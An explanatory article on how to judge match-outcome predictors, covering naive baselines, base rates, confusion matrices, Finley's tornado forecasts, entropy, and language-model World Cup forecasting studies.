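# Judging a match-outcome predictor against base rates when the contest is nearly even

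## What a match predictor claims, and what 50 percent can mean

A match predictor is a person, a formula or a computer program that names the result of a game before it starts. Statisticians have built football predictors from past scores since the early 1980s. Bookmakers' odds also serve as predictions, and the makers of online games predict results to form evenly matched teams. In the summer of 2026, several research groups used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to forecast every match of the football World Cup. The simplest way to judge any of these predictors is to count how often it was right.

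Predictors of league football matches often get about half of the results right. In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, Pitcan (2026) ran a standard goals model on 2,660 matches in Serie A, the top Italian league. The model predicted the correct result in 53.4 percent of them, compared with 54.8 percent for the betting market. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 52.19 percent for a neural network built on the links between players and teams.

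Some accuracy figures near 50 percent do reflect failure, but others take real information about the teams to reach, even though a coin toss is also right half the time. The same problem arises in weather forecasting. Mason and Weigel (2009), in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes*, note that people expect forecasts to be right at least half the time, since otherwise one might as well guess. Yet the three-month outlooks of the US Climate Prediction Center are skilful with an accuracy of around 40 percent or less, while a famous set of tornado forecasts was almost 97 percent accurate and arguably not skilful. To interpret an accuracy figure, a judge needs to know what the forecaster was choosing between and how well someone could have done without looking at the particular case.

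### Picks and probabilities

A predictor's output can be a pick or a probability forecast. A pick is a single outcome, such as "home win". A probability forecast divides 100 percent among all the possible outcomes, for instance 45 percent for a home win, 28 for a draw and 27 for an away win. The outcomes a predictor covers are its outcome labels, and this example has three.

Football studies usually turn a probability forecast into a pick by taking the outcome with the highest probability. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models for home, draw and away probabilities before each of the 104 World Cup matches. They counted a forecast as right if the outcome it rated most likely happened. If two outcomes tied for most likely, the forecast earned half a point if either happened.

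This step discards information, especially in close matches. A forecast of 45, 28 and 27 percent and a forecast of 90, 7 and 3 percent both become "home win" and count the same. Suppose news of an injured goalkeeper leads a forecaster to cut the home side's chance from 60 percent to 40, with 31 for the draw and 29 for the visitors. The pick is still "home win", despite the large change in the forecast. Schröder and colleagues therefore used the Brier score, a squared-error score that covers all three probabilities, as their main measure.

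A predictor's accuracy also depends on how the analyst turns its probabilities into a pick. Liang (2026), in *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation*, applied a goals model, which gives a probability to every exact score, to the first 150 matches of the 2025–26 English Premier League season. Liang added up the probabilities of the scores that make a home win, a draw and an away win, then picked the outcome with the largest sum. This method got 80 matches right, or 53.3 percent. Picking the result of the single most likely score, using the same probabilities, got 48 right, or 32.0 percent.

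In a made-up example, the most likely score is a 1–1 draw, at 12 percent, while 1–0, 2–1 and 2–0 have probabilities of 10, 9 and 8 percent. But those three home wins add up to 27 percent, so if all the draws together come to 25 percent, a home win is more likely than a draw.

### Accuracy, base rate and naive baseline

Accuracy is the share of matches the predictor gets right. The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs across all matches of the kind being studied. Over nineteen Serie A seasons, Pitcan found that 44.1 percent of matches were home wins, 26.2 percent were draws and 29.8 percent were away wins.

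Someone who always picks the home side will be right in 44.1 percent of those matches without knowing who is playing. The accuracy of such a rule, which relies only on base rates, is a naive baseline, and a predictor's accuracy means little until we compare it with one. An earlier Pitcan study, from 2018, reported 53.0 percent accuracy and compared that with 33 percent, the accuracy of blind guessing among three outcomes. Pitcan now lists the comparison among that study's errors, because a good part of the margin came from home teams winning more often than visitors.

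The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization, also cautions in its guide to checking forecasts that accuracy is simple and intuitive but heavily influenced by the most common category.

### Three readings of 50 percent

The first case is a contest with two outcomes and evenly matched sides, which online games produce on purpose. The matchmaking system in *CHAMP* (2026) predicts the win rate for different ways of assigning ten players to teams and positions, then chooses the assignment whose predicted win rate is closest to 50 percent. If this works, each side wins about half the games. Tossing a coin or always naming the same side is then right about half the time, so a predictor with 50 percent accuracy has shown no ability to pick winners.

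When a predictor is right only about 50 percent of the time, the predictor may be weak, or the games may leave little to predict. In one known case, the predictor was much of the problem. Microsoft's *TrueSkill 2* (2018) covers rating players in Halo 5, a shooter game whose matchmaking aims for fair games. The older rating system, which used only who won and who lost, correctly predicted 52 percent of match outcomes. Its successor, which also uses information such as kill counts and a player's tendency to quit, correctly predicted 68 percent.

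League football matches have three possible outcomes, so 50 percent accuracy may beat every naive rule, depending on the league's base rates. It does in Serie A, where always picking the home side is right 44.1 percent of the time, but that same rule would beat 50 percent in a league where home teams won 55 percent of matches.

For exact scores, 50 percent would be extraordinary. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCupArena*, tested 13 AI systems on the World Cup and found that they predicted the exact score in 10.3 to 17.2 percent of matches. The score that the bookmaker BetVictor rated most likely was right in 16.3 percent of matches, and the most popular guess in a group of football fans was right in 15.6 percent. Someone who reports 50 percent is claiming about three times the accuracy of the best of these, so a judge should first check whether the predictions were really made before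 the matches.

*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with almost the same name, had six language models answer seven questions about each of the 104 World Cup matches, so several kinds of question can be compared on the same matches. The handicap question in the table gives one team an imaginary head start in goals, which bookmakers use to even out a match.

| Question | Possible answers | Average accuracy of the six models (%) |
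|---|---|---|
| Result | home win, draw, away win | 63.9 |
| Total goals above or below 2.5 | over, under | 56.9 |
| Do both teams score? | yes, no | 55.0 |
| Result after the handicap | home side, level, away side | 54.5 |
| Total goals odd or even | odd, even | 49.4 |
| Half-time and full-time results together | nine combinations | 32.7 |
| Exact score | any score | 13.5 |

An accuracy percentage is close to useless without its outcome labels. The models, matches and information were the same in every row, yet accuracy ranged from 13.5 to 63.9 percent. The 49.4 percent for odd or even goals is no better than a coin toss. The 32.7 percent for half-time and full-time results is lower, but it is nearly three times the 11.1 percent that blind guessing among nine combinations would give.

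The labels also need a rule that decides which one applies. In the studies by Wang, Bian and colleagues and by Schröder and colleagues, the score after 90 minutes and stoppage time decides the result. A knockout match that one team wins on penalties counts as a draw. Schröder and colleagues asked separately which team would advance, and a predictor can be right about the result but wrong about which team advances.

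### An invented table of 1,000 matches

The following table describes an imaginary predictor that picked one of three results for each of 1,000 league matches. The numbers are invented, but the base rates are close to those of Serie A.

| | Picked home win | Picked draw | Picked away win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual home win** | 345 | 15 | 80 | 440 |
| **Actual draw** | 160 | 15 | 85 | 260 |
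| **Actual away win** | 135 | 10 | 155 | 300 |
| **Total** | 640 | 40 | 320 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. Each match is counted in one of the nine inner cells. The row shows what happened, and the column shows what the predictor picked. For example, the top right inner cell holds the 80 matches in which the predictor picked the visitors and the home side won.

The correct picks lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right: 345 home wins, 15 draws and 155 away wins. They add up to 515, so the accuracy is 51.5 percent. The other six cells show the 485 mistakes by type.

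The totals on the right count the actual results, so they would be the same for any predictor tested on these matches. Dividing them by 1,000 gives base rates of 44 percent for home wins, 26 percent for draws and 30 percent for away wins. The totals along the bottom show how often the predictor chose each outcome. It predicted 640 home wins, though home sides won 440 matches, and only 40 draws, though 260 matches ended level.

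Real predictors also pick too few draws. Each of the six language models tested by Wang, Bian and colleagues picked between 8 and 14 draws at a World Cup that had 27. No method compared in *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* got above 37 percent accuracy on draws, well below the figures for wins and losses.

Some authors put the picks in the rows and the actual results in the columns, so it helps to check the labels before reading such a table. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of early disputes about judging forecasts, reprints one from 1889 in which a forecaster named Clayton sorted 154 predictions from the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts by the predicted weather and the actual weather. Clayton liked the arrangement because it showed "at a glance" where the predictions did well and where they did badly. A single accuracy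 figure cannot show this, since many different tables share the same 51.5 percent.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The dispute that gave Murphy's history its title is the opposite of the football case, because the forecasts were very accurate but did worse than a naive rule. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Out of 2,803 forecasts, he announced a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes came where he had forecast none. In the remaining 2,680 cases he forecast no tornado and none came, so 2,708 of his forecasts, or 96.6 percent, were correct.

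Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed to a "serious fallacy" in this way of counting. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a person who said "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2 percent of them.

Finley's forecasts contained real information about tornadoes, but the percentage of correct forecasts was a bad way to detect it. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that if a forecaster announced 100 tornadoes at random, about 2 would come true, compared with Finley's 28. Mason and Weigel paired every case that had a tornado with every case that didn't, and checked whether Finley's forecasts distinguished the two. Counting half a point when both forecasts were the same, he scored about 76 percent, where guessing would score 50.

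A football predictor that is less accurate than the naive baseline may still carry information, particularly in its probabilities, while a high accuracy may come entirely from the base rate. According to Murphy, Clayton argued in 1889 that forecasts have value only to the extent that they do better than a statement of well-known facts about the local climate. In football, the comparable well-known fact is that the home side wins more often than the visitors.

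### The questions in order

Someone judging a predictor with 51.5 percent accuracy can work through the following questions in order, because the later answers are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

1. Which outcomes was the predictor choosing between, and what rule settled them?
2. How accurate is the best rule that uses nothing about the particular match?
3. How accurate could a forecaster be who knew the true chances in every match?
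4. For each outcome, how often is the predictor right when it picks that outcome (precision), and how many of the actual cases does it find (recall)?
5. Is the margin over the naive baseline larger than luck would produce in this number of matches?
6. If the predictor gives probabilities, how much better do they score than a simple reference forecast, such as the base rates?
7. Do outcomes with a stated chance of 40 percent happen about 40 percent of the time, and do the forecasts separate likely winners from unlikely ones?
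8. Does the predictor add anything to the betting odds available before the match?

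## Choosing the naive baseline

Once the outcome labels are clear, a judge needs to know how accurate a rule can be without any information about the particular match. Some such rules are much easier to beat than others. The imaginary predictor from the table of 1,000 matches is 51.5 percent accurate, which is 18 percentage points better than the easiest rule to beat and 7.5 points better than the hardest.

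### Rules that ignore the match

Uniform guessing picks each outcome equally often. With three outcomes it is right in 33.3 percent of matches on average, whatever the base rates.

Guessing in proportion to the base rates does slightly better. In Serie A, a person who guesses this way picks the home side in a random 44.1 percent of matches and is right in 44.1 percent of those, so correct home picks make up 0.441 × 0.441, or 19.4 percent, of all matches. Correct draw picks add 6.9 percent and correct away picks 8.9 percent, for about 35.2 percent in total. In general, the expected accuracy of this rule is the sum of the squared base rates.

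Always picking a home win, the most common outcome, is right in 44.1 percent of Serie A matches, and no rule that ignores the details of the match has a higher expected accuracy. If such a rule picks home wins, draws and away wins in shares *a*, *b* and *c* of all matches, its expected accuracy is 0.441*a* + 0.262*b* + 0.298*c*. This is a weighted average of the three base rates, so it can't exceed the largest.

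The same formula gives a baseline fitted to one predictor. If the imaginary predictor's 1,000 picks were shuffled, it would still name 640 home wins, 40 draws and 320 away wins, but in random matches. Its expected accuracy would then be 0.64 × 44 + 0.04 × 26 + 0.32 × 30, or 38.8 percent. Its actual accuracy of 51.5 percent is well above that, so the picks do match the results better than random assignment would. But 38.8 percent is easier to beat than the 44 percent from always picking the home side.

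scikit-learn, a widely used software library for machine learning, includes all three basic rules under the names "uniform", "stratified" (guessing in proportion to the base rates) and "most_frequent". The names are worth knowing, because an author who reports beating a "stratified" baseline in Serie A has chosen a target about nine points lower than "most_frequent".

Always predicting the most common outcome can be more accurate than some serious forecasting attempts. Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues describe a 2017 contest in *The Open International Soccer Database for Machine Learning*. Entrants received the results of 216,743 league matches and had to forecast 206 future matches. The organisers added two baselines, one using the base rates of the whole database and one using those of each league. Home wins were the most common result in all 52 leagues, so both baselines picked the home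 side every time and were right in 45.15 percent of matches. Four of the nine competing teams were less accurate than the baselines, and the best team reached 53.9 percent.

### Picking the side with the higher rating

A rating rule is harder to beat because it uses information about the two sides, though only their past results. Most such rules derive from the Elo system, which was invented for chess. Each side has a rating, and after every game the winner takes points from the loser, taking more when the win was less expected.

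In football the rule also has to allow for home advantage. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, tuned an Elo system on matches from seasons that began before 2021, as a baseline for a more elaborate model. The best setting added 100 points to the home side's rating. Their formula first turns each rating into a strength:

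- home strength *h* = 10^((home rating + 100)/400)
- away strength *v* = 10^(away rating/400)

The probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win are then in the proportions *h* : 0.8√(*hv*) : *v*. For two teams with equal ratings, they are about 46, 28 and 26 percent, which is close to the base rates of an ordinary league. An away win is the most likely outcome only if the visitors' rating is more than 100 points higher.

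This baseline never picks a draw. The square root of *hv* lies between *h* and *v*, so 0.8 times that root is always smaller than the larger of the two. In Serie A, a rule of this kind gets the 26.2 percent of matches that end in draws wrong, so its accuracy depends on how well it separates home wins from away wins.

How much a rating adds depends on the competition. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* (Csurilla and Csató, 2026) covers 600 matches in the Champions League and Europa League, the two main European club tournaments. A benchmark that used only the frequency of each result in earlier seasons was right 51.0 percent of the time. A model that used the difference between the teams' Elo ratings at the start of the season, along with facts such as the venue, was right 55.8 percent.

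*Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (Allen and Savala, 2025) reports that always picking the home team was right in 53.15 percent of games from 2016 to 2019. FiveThirtyEight's Elo-based forecasts, which also allow for travel, rest and the starting pitcher, were right in 56.96 percent. The paper's best model reached 62.94 percent, nearly ten points better than the home-team rule but only six better than FiveThirtyEight. That model uses team statistics from the current season, so a judge would want to check that they came only from games played before the one being predicted, as FiveThirtyEight's ratings did, before accepting even the six-point gain.

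The range is wider in video games. Thorrez's *EsportsBench* tested 11 rating systems on competitive matches in 20 games, leaving out the few draws so that a coin toss would be right half the time. Elo's accuracy averaged 65.1 percent, but it was 60.0 percent in StarCraft I and 79.8 percent in StarCraft II. A new predictor with 70 percent accuracy would beat Elo by 10 percentage points in StarCraft I but trail it by almost as much in StarCraft II.

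A rating baseline also needs good settings, because a badly tuned one makes the predictor compared with it look better than it is. For each system and game, Thorrez tried 1,000 combinations of settings over a broad range, then another 1,000 around the best of them. The best system was Glicko 2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and on average it beat Elo by less than one percentage point.

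### Pitcan's Serie A study and its corrections

Pitcan's study covers all 7,220 Serie A matches from 2007–08 to 2025–26. Its goals model rates each club's attack and defence separately, adds a home advantage, and halves a match's weight every 347 days.

Pitcan used a walk-forward design to test the model under the conditions a forecaster would have faced at the time. This meant fitting the model to the matches before a certain date, forecasting the next fortnight, then moving the date forward and fitting the model again. Pitcan chose settings, such as the rate at which old matches lose weight, using the six seasons from 2013–14 to 2018–19, then scored the forecasts for the 2,660 matches of the next seven seasons once. Trying many settings on the test matches and reporting the best one overstates the accuracy.

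In the same test, a base-rate forecaster that used only how often each result had occurred before each date was right in 40.6 percent of the matches. Pitcan argues that this is the proper baseline, rather than the 33 percent expected from uniform guessing. The goals model was right in 53.4 percent, which is 12.8 points above the base-rate forecaster. Its margin would be about 20 points over uniform guessing and about 9 points over the home-win rate for all nineteen seasons, 44.1 percent.

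Pitcan's results also show 40.6 percent accuracy for a uniform forecast, which gives each outcome a one-third chance. The likely reason is how the program breaks ties between equal probabilities. If it takes the first outcome on its list, and that outcome is a home win, it will pick the home side every time. Csurilla and Csató state their tie-breaking order (home win, draw, away win), so readers can check for this effect.

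The study began as a correction of Pitcan's 2018 paper, whose comparison with uniform guessing had inflated its margin by roughly seven points. The earlier paper also gave accuracy figures for single outcomes. Accuracy for away wins is the share of matches in which a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) correctly predicted whether the visitors would win. The visitors won 60 of the 218 matches in the paper's confusion matrices, so a rule that never predicts an away win is right 72.5 percent of the time. The four classifiers scored 72.9, 69.7, 68.4 and 45.9 percent, so the best of them beat that rule by one match.

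For home wins, a rule that never predicts a home win scores 57.8 percent, and one classifier got exactly the same score. Pitcan infers that this classifier never predicted a home win. That is plausible, but a classifier that predicted some home wins correctly and others incorrectly could also get that score.

The imaginary predictor has the same problem. It is right about whether the visitors win in 690 of the 1,000 matches, counting the 155 away wins it picked and the 535 matches where it picked another result and the visitors didn't win. Never picking an away win would be right in 700. On draws, the predictor is right in 730 matches, against 740 for never picking one. Yet it beats the best constant rule by 7.5 percentage points when it has to choose among all three results. A single-outcome accuracy of around 70 percent mostly reflects how uncommon the outcome is. Picks that are less accurate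 than the constant rule can still be useful, as Finley's tornado forecasts showed.

Pitcan also lists smaller errors. The confusion matrices contain 218 matches, although the paper reported a test set of 320. One table has the wrong classifier's name. A formula for recent form divides by the number of matches instead of the sum of their weights, which shrinks the result to about a ninth of the correct value.

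### The right competition and the right years

Anyone who has the results of the test matches can apply the baseline rule to them. But readers often have only a reported accuracy and must take the base rate from another source, which has to cover the same competition in about the same years.

The years used for the baseline matter because home advantage has declined. In Serie A, Pitcan found that home teams won 47.5 percent of matches in 2007–13 but only 40.2 percent in 2023–26. A predictor that was right 45 percent of the time in the later period would look worse than always picking the home side if it were compared with the older figure, but it would be almost five percentage points better than the baseline for its own period.

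Home advantage has declined outside Italy too. Shelopugin and Sirotkin measured it in domestic league matches around the world as the average gap in league points between the home and away teams. The gap fell from about 0.65 points per match in the early 2000s to 0.49 in 2018 and 0.39 in 2025.

The home-win rate can change suddenly. *No Fans–No Pressure*, a study of football during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared matches in the top leagues of eight countries. Home teams won 48.1 percent of matches with crowds in 2018/19 and 39.8 percent of matches in empty stadiums in 2019/20.

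Differences between competitions are even larger. In Dubitzky and colleagues' database, which ends in 2017, home teams won 39.6 percent of matches in Japan's second division and 54.4 percent in Algeria's top division. A predictor with 51.5 percent accuracy would do 12 points better than the home-team rule in Japan and 3 points worse in Algeria. In the European tournaments studied by Csurilla and Csató, it would almost match the benchmark.

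Taking the base rate from a single recent season is risky because small samples vary a lot. *On the fairness of single round-robin tournaments* (2026) reports home win rates for the part of the Hungarian league season in which each team meets every other team once. The rate averaged 44.2 percent over eleven seasons but ranged from 36.4 to 57.6 percent. Using several recent seasons of the same league is a reasonable compromise. Shelopugin and Sirotkin keep older matches but reduce their weight by 5 percent every quarter when estimating their model, so a match's weight halves after about 3.4 seasons.

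The analyst should also use past data to choose which outcome the baseline picks. Choosing the most common outcome in the test results gives the baseline the benefit of hindsight. This rarely matters in league football, where home wins are nearly always the most common result, but it matters more in an even contest with two outcomes. If a red team and a blue team with equal chances play 100 games, the luckier colour will win about 54 of them on average. If that colour is blue, "always pick blue" may seem to be 54 percent accurate, though nobody could have known beforehand which colour to pick.

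### When the order of the names reveals the winner

A base rate can also come from how people keep records. In the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, the order of the two players in a record has no meaning. Yet Thorrez found that the winner comes first in 58 percent of the records, because volunteers enter the results afterwards and often put the winner first.

The rule "always pick the first player" would therefore appear to be right 58 percent of the time, although no forecaster could use it before a match. A machine-learning model given the players in that order may learn the rule and reach 58 percent accuracy without any information about skill. Rating systems that use only the difference between two ratings avoid this problem, because swapping the players just reverses the forecast.

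Records of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts promotion, are a more extreme case. They label one fighter red and the other blue. In the data used in *FightTracker* (2023), the red fighter won 959 of 967 fights before 2010 and the blue fighter won none. From 2010 onwards, red won 57.7 percent of 5,451 fights, and *FightTracker* used only these later fights to get a proper baseline. Whether 57.7 percent is a fair baseline depends on when the fighters got their colours. If the promoter assigned them before the fight and tended to give red to the stronger fighter, a forecaster could have used that information. If someone filled in the colours afterwards, the figure has the same defect as the one for Melee.

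Shuffling the order of the two names in every record brings the first-name rule back to about 50 percent. The analyst should do this before both training and testing the predictor. The order can carry real information in some games, such as League of Legends and Dota 2, where it may show which side of the map a team has. The analyst should keep that information in a separate column.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

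| Claim about the predictor | Baseline it should beat |
|---|---|
| Its picks fit the particular matches | Its own picks in shuffled order |
| It adds something to general knowledge of the competition | Always picking the commonest outcome |
| It can tell whether one particular outcome will happen | Always giving the commoner answer, yes or no |
| It adds something to the sides' past results | A well-tuned rating, with home advantage where there is one |
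| It adds something to public information | Betting odds, a stronger reference than any of the above |

Uniform guessing is a fair baseline only when the outcomes are about equally common, as in a video game that forms balanced teams. Guessing in proportion to the base rates is rarely a good baseline, because always picking the most common outcome is just as simple and at least as accurate.

What an accuracy figure shows depends on the baseline it is compared with. The six language models that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested on the 2026 World Cup averaged 63.9 percent on match results. Uniform guessing would have scored 33.3 percent and always giving the most common result 45.2 percent, so the models clearly used information about the teams. But always picking the bookmaker's favourite would have scored 64.4 percent, so there is no sign that the models' picks added anything to what the public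 already knew.

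## How the number of possible outcomes changes the difficulty

Predicting the exact score of a match is harder than predicting the winner, even with the same knowledge of the teams. If a question has K equally likely outcomes, any guess has a 1/K chance of being right. That is 50 percent for two outcomes, 33.3 percent for three and 11.1 percent for nine.

Outcomes are rarely equally likely, though, so their number, K, can be a badly misleading measure of difficulty. Finley's tornado forecasts had two labels, so 1/K was 50 percent, but always saying "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. For exact scores, 1/K is practically zero because goals have no upper limit. Yet Wang, Bian and colleagues report that the most common scoreline at the 2026 World Cup occurred in 14 of 104 matches, or 13.5 percent.

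Even a slight imbalance in base rates can make a predictor look more skilled than it is. The six language models in that study averaged 55.0 percent accuracy in predicting whether both teams would score, five points better than a coin toss. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 54.8 percent. On whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals, the models averaged 56.9 percent, against 53.8 percent for the more common answer.

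### Entropy and the effective number of outcomes

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, using all the base rates instead of just their number. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, it is

H = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + … + *p*ₖ log₂(1/*p*ₖ)

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest, at log₂ K, when all the outcomes are equally likely. For the Serie A base rates, the terms are:

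- home win: 0.441 × 1.18 = 0.52
- draw: 0.262 × 1.93 = 0.51
- away win: 0.298 × 1.75 = 0.52

The entropy of Serie A results is about 1.55 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three outcomes. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of outcomes, meaning the number of equally likely outcomes that would be just as uncertain. This is about 2.9 out of 3 for Serie A and 1.1 out of 2 for Finley's tornadoes.

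A simple model gives a rough estimate of the number of effective outcomes when predicting exact scores. Suppose the home side averages 1.5 goals and the visitors 1.2, and each side's goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events. The chances of a home win, a draw and an away win are then about 44, 25 and 30 percent, much like Serie A. The entropy of the exact score is about 4.3 bits, or about 19 effective outcomes.

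The naive baseline should be the probability of the most likely outcome, not one divided by the effective number, which is based on entropy and so depends on all the probabilities. In this model the effective number is 19, and one in 19 is about 5 percent, but the most likely score, 1–1, has a 12 percent chance.

Entropy estimates also tend to be too low in small samples. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) deals with this problem in data on the emotions readers see in a text. The average shortfall is about (effective number − 1)/(2*n* ln 2) bits, where *n* is the number of observations. With 19 effective scorelines and 104 matches, that is about 0.13 bits, enough to make 19 outcomes look like 17 or 18. For three results over 7,220 Serie A matches, the shortfall is negligible.

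### One match scored three ways

The table shows the best pick for three versions of the question in a match where the home side has a 40 percent chance of winning, the visitors have a 33 percent chance, and the chance of a draw is 27 percent. It also includes Serie A baselines for comparison.

| Question | Best pick | Chance of being right (%) | Naive baseline in Serie A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win, draw or away win? | home win | 40 | 44.1 |
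| Home win or away win, ignoring draws? | home win | 55 | 59.7 |
| Home win or not? | not | 60 | 55.9 |

The 55 percent comes from dividing 40, the chance of a home win, by 73, the combined chance of a home or away win. The last row combines the draw and the away win into one label, which has a 60 percent chance. The forecaster has the same information in all three rows, yet from the first row to the last, the chance of being right rises by 20 points and the pick changes from "home win" to "not a home win".

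Merging outcomes never makes the best pick less likely to be right, because a merged outcome is at least as probable as each of its parts. In this match, merging the draw and the away win lowers the entropy from 1.57 bits to 0.97. The forecaster no longer has to predict which of the two will happen, and that uncertainty accounted for the other 0.60 bits.

Fano's inequality relates the entropy H of a question with K possible outcomes to the chance *e* of answering it wrong: H ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(K − 1). Here *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a two-outcome question with chances *e* and 1 − *e*. For the three-outcome version of this match, the inequality implies that any forecaster must be wrong at least 59 percent of the time. The exact minimum is 60 percent, since the best pick has a 40 percent chance. Inoshita prefers the exact figure when the probabilities are known, because Fano's limit is looser.

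Changing the labels has similar effects over a whole season. The next table uses the imaginary predictor's picks from the table of 1,000 matches, unchanged.

| Question | Accuracy (%) | Naive baseline (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win, draw or away win? | 51.5 | 44.0 | +7.5 |
| Home win or away win, ignoring drawn matches? | 67.6 | 59.5 | +8.1 |
| Home win or not? | 61.0 | 56.0 | +5.0 |
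| Away win or not? | 69.0 | 70.0 | −1.0 |
| Draw or not? | 73.0 | 74.0 | −1.0 |

The jump to 67.6 percent comes from removing the 260 drawn matches, only 15 of which the predictor got right. *EsportsBench* also leaves out draws, but they are rare in those games. In football, about a quarter of matches are draws, so an analyst who drops them is judging the predictor on a set of matches that no forecaster could have selected beforehand.

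### Results and exact scores in LLM-SoccerArena

Splitting labels has the opposite effect, and LLM-SoccerArena measured it by collecting a result forecast and an exact score from the same model at the same moment. Schröder and colleagues chose seven models from different companies, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model forecast every match of the 2026 World Cup under 12 conditions, which combined:

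- three times: the opening of the tournament stage, 24 hours before kickoff and 2 hours before kickoff
- two levels of information: with or without web search
- two orders of answering: the likeliest score first or the result probabilities first

Seven models each forecast 104 matches under 12 conditions, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. The prompt gave only basic facts, such as the teams, the stage, the kickoff time and the venue. It left out recent form, injuries and odds, so a model had to get such information from its training or by searching. Each answer contained the outcome probabilities, a predicted score, the expected number of goals for each side, a confidence level and a short reason. The system stored every forecast before the result entered the database, so a model could not have looked up the answer.

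In the forecasts made a day before kickoff, the models predicted the result correctly in roughly 60 to 64 percent of matches and the exact score in 11.5 to 15.4 percent. The order of answering did not significantly change either figure.

The naive baselines come from Wang, Bian and colleagues, who covered the same matches. Always picking the most common result would be right 45.2 percent of the time, and always picking the most common score would be right 13.5 percent of the time. The result baseline may be slightly too high for LLM-SoccerArena. Both studies use the 90-minute score, but Wang, Bian and colleagues count 27 draws, while Schröder and colleagues give a draw rate of 27.9 percent, or 29 draws. If the two extra draws came from the most common result, its share would fall to 43.3 percent.

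On results, the models beat the baseline by at least 14 points, and the lower ends of their 95 percent confidence intervals are around 50 percent or higher. On exact scores, all seven intervals include 13.5 percent, so judged by exact scores alone, the models would seem to have almost no skill at predicting football.

The exact-score baseline has an unfair advantage, however, because it uses the scoreline that turned out to be most common. Several scorelines have similar chances, so at least one is likely to occur more often than expected. If five scorelines each had a true chance of 10 percent, the most frequent of them would still occur in about 14 of 104 matches on average, as often as the most common score actually did. A forecaster who had to choose one scoreline beforehand would probably have been right less than 13.5 percent of the time.

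In the Poisson model above, even a forecaster who always knew the result in advance would get most scores wrong. They would pick 1–0 for home wins, 1–1 for draws and 0–1 for away wins, and would be right about 30 percent of the time. Knowing the result removes only about 1.5 of the 4.3 bits of uncertainty about the score, which leaves as much uncertainty as six or seven equally likely scores.

A predicted score is also an unreliable guide to the predicted result. Schröder and colleagues checked how often a model's most likely score matched its most probable result, as when a predicted score of 2–1 accompanied a predicted home win. The two agreed in 62.4 to 83.8 percent of forecasts, depending on the condition. Disagreements are not necessarily mistakes, as in the earlier example where the most likely score was 1–1.

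Balanced matches can look harder to predict than lopsided ones when the task is to predict the result, but easier when it is to predict the exact score. Wang, Gui and colleagues compared balanced World Cup matches, in which the betting market gave no result more than a 50 percent chance, with lopsided ones, in which one result had at least a 65 percent chance. Their AI systems averaged 55.4 percent on results in the balanced matches and 75.5 percent in the lopsided ones. On exact scores, they averaged 14.0 percent in the balanced matches and 9.6 percent in the lopsided ones.

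The exact-score drop may be due to chance in one tournament or to badly chosen scores. In a Poisson model, the most likely score has about a 13 percent chance if both sides average 1.3 goals, and about a 14 percent chance if one side averages 2.5 and the other 0.6. A strong favourite therefore doesn't necessarily make the score harder to guess.

The ranking of predictors can also change when they are scored on exact scores instead of results. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten AI assistants forecast the 72 group matches before the tournament began. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most results right, 46, but only 6 exact scores. Qwen 3.7 and Perplexity Pro got the most exact scores, 10 each, but tied for last on results, with 42 each. Differences of four matches out of 72 are small enough to be luck, so neither ranking is good evidence of which assistant forecasts better.

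### How far luck can carry a guesser

The accuracy someone could reach by luck depends on the number of labels and the number of cases. Neuroscientists face this problem when they train programs to classify brain recordings, and several studies use a method that Combrisson and Jerbi described in 2015. The method treats each case as an independent guess with a 1/K chance of being right, where K is the number of labels, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate how much the total number of correct guesses would vary. It then sets a threshold accuracy that guessing alone would exceed no more than 5 percent of the time.

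*From pronounced to imagined*, a study of decoding speech from brain signals, reports a threshold of 58.75 percent for two words and 80 recordings, and 24.5 percent for five words and 200 recordings. *See, Hear, or Feel*, which tested a way of answering four-option questions through brain activity, shows the effect of sample size alone. Its threshold was 33.3 percent with 72 trials and 44.4 percent with 18, although a guesser would average 25 percent either way.

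Predictors can score well on small samples by chance. According to *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Combrisson and Jerbi found that programs could reach 70 percent accuracy on small two-class data sets whose labels carried no information. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* gives 100 cases as the minimum for the binomial threshold to match the result of repeatedly shuffling the labels. The World Cup, with 104 matches, is just above that minimum.

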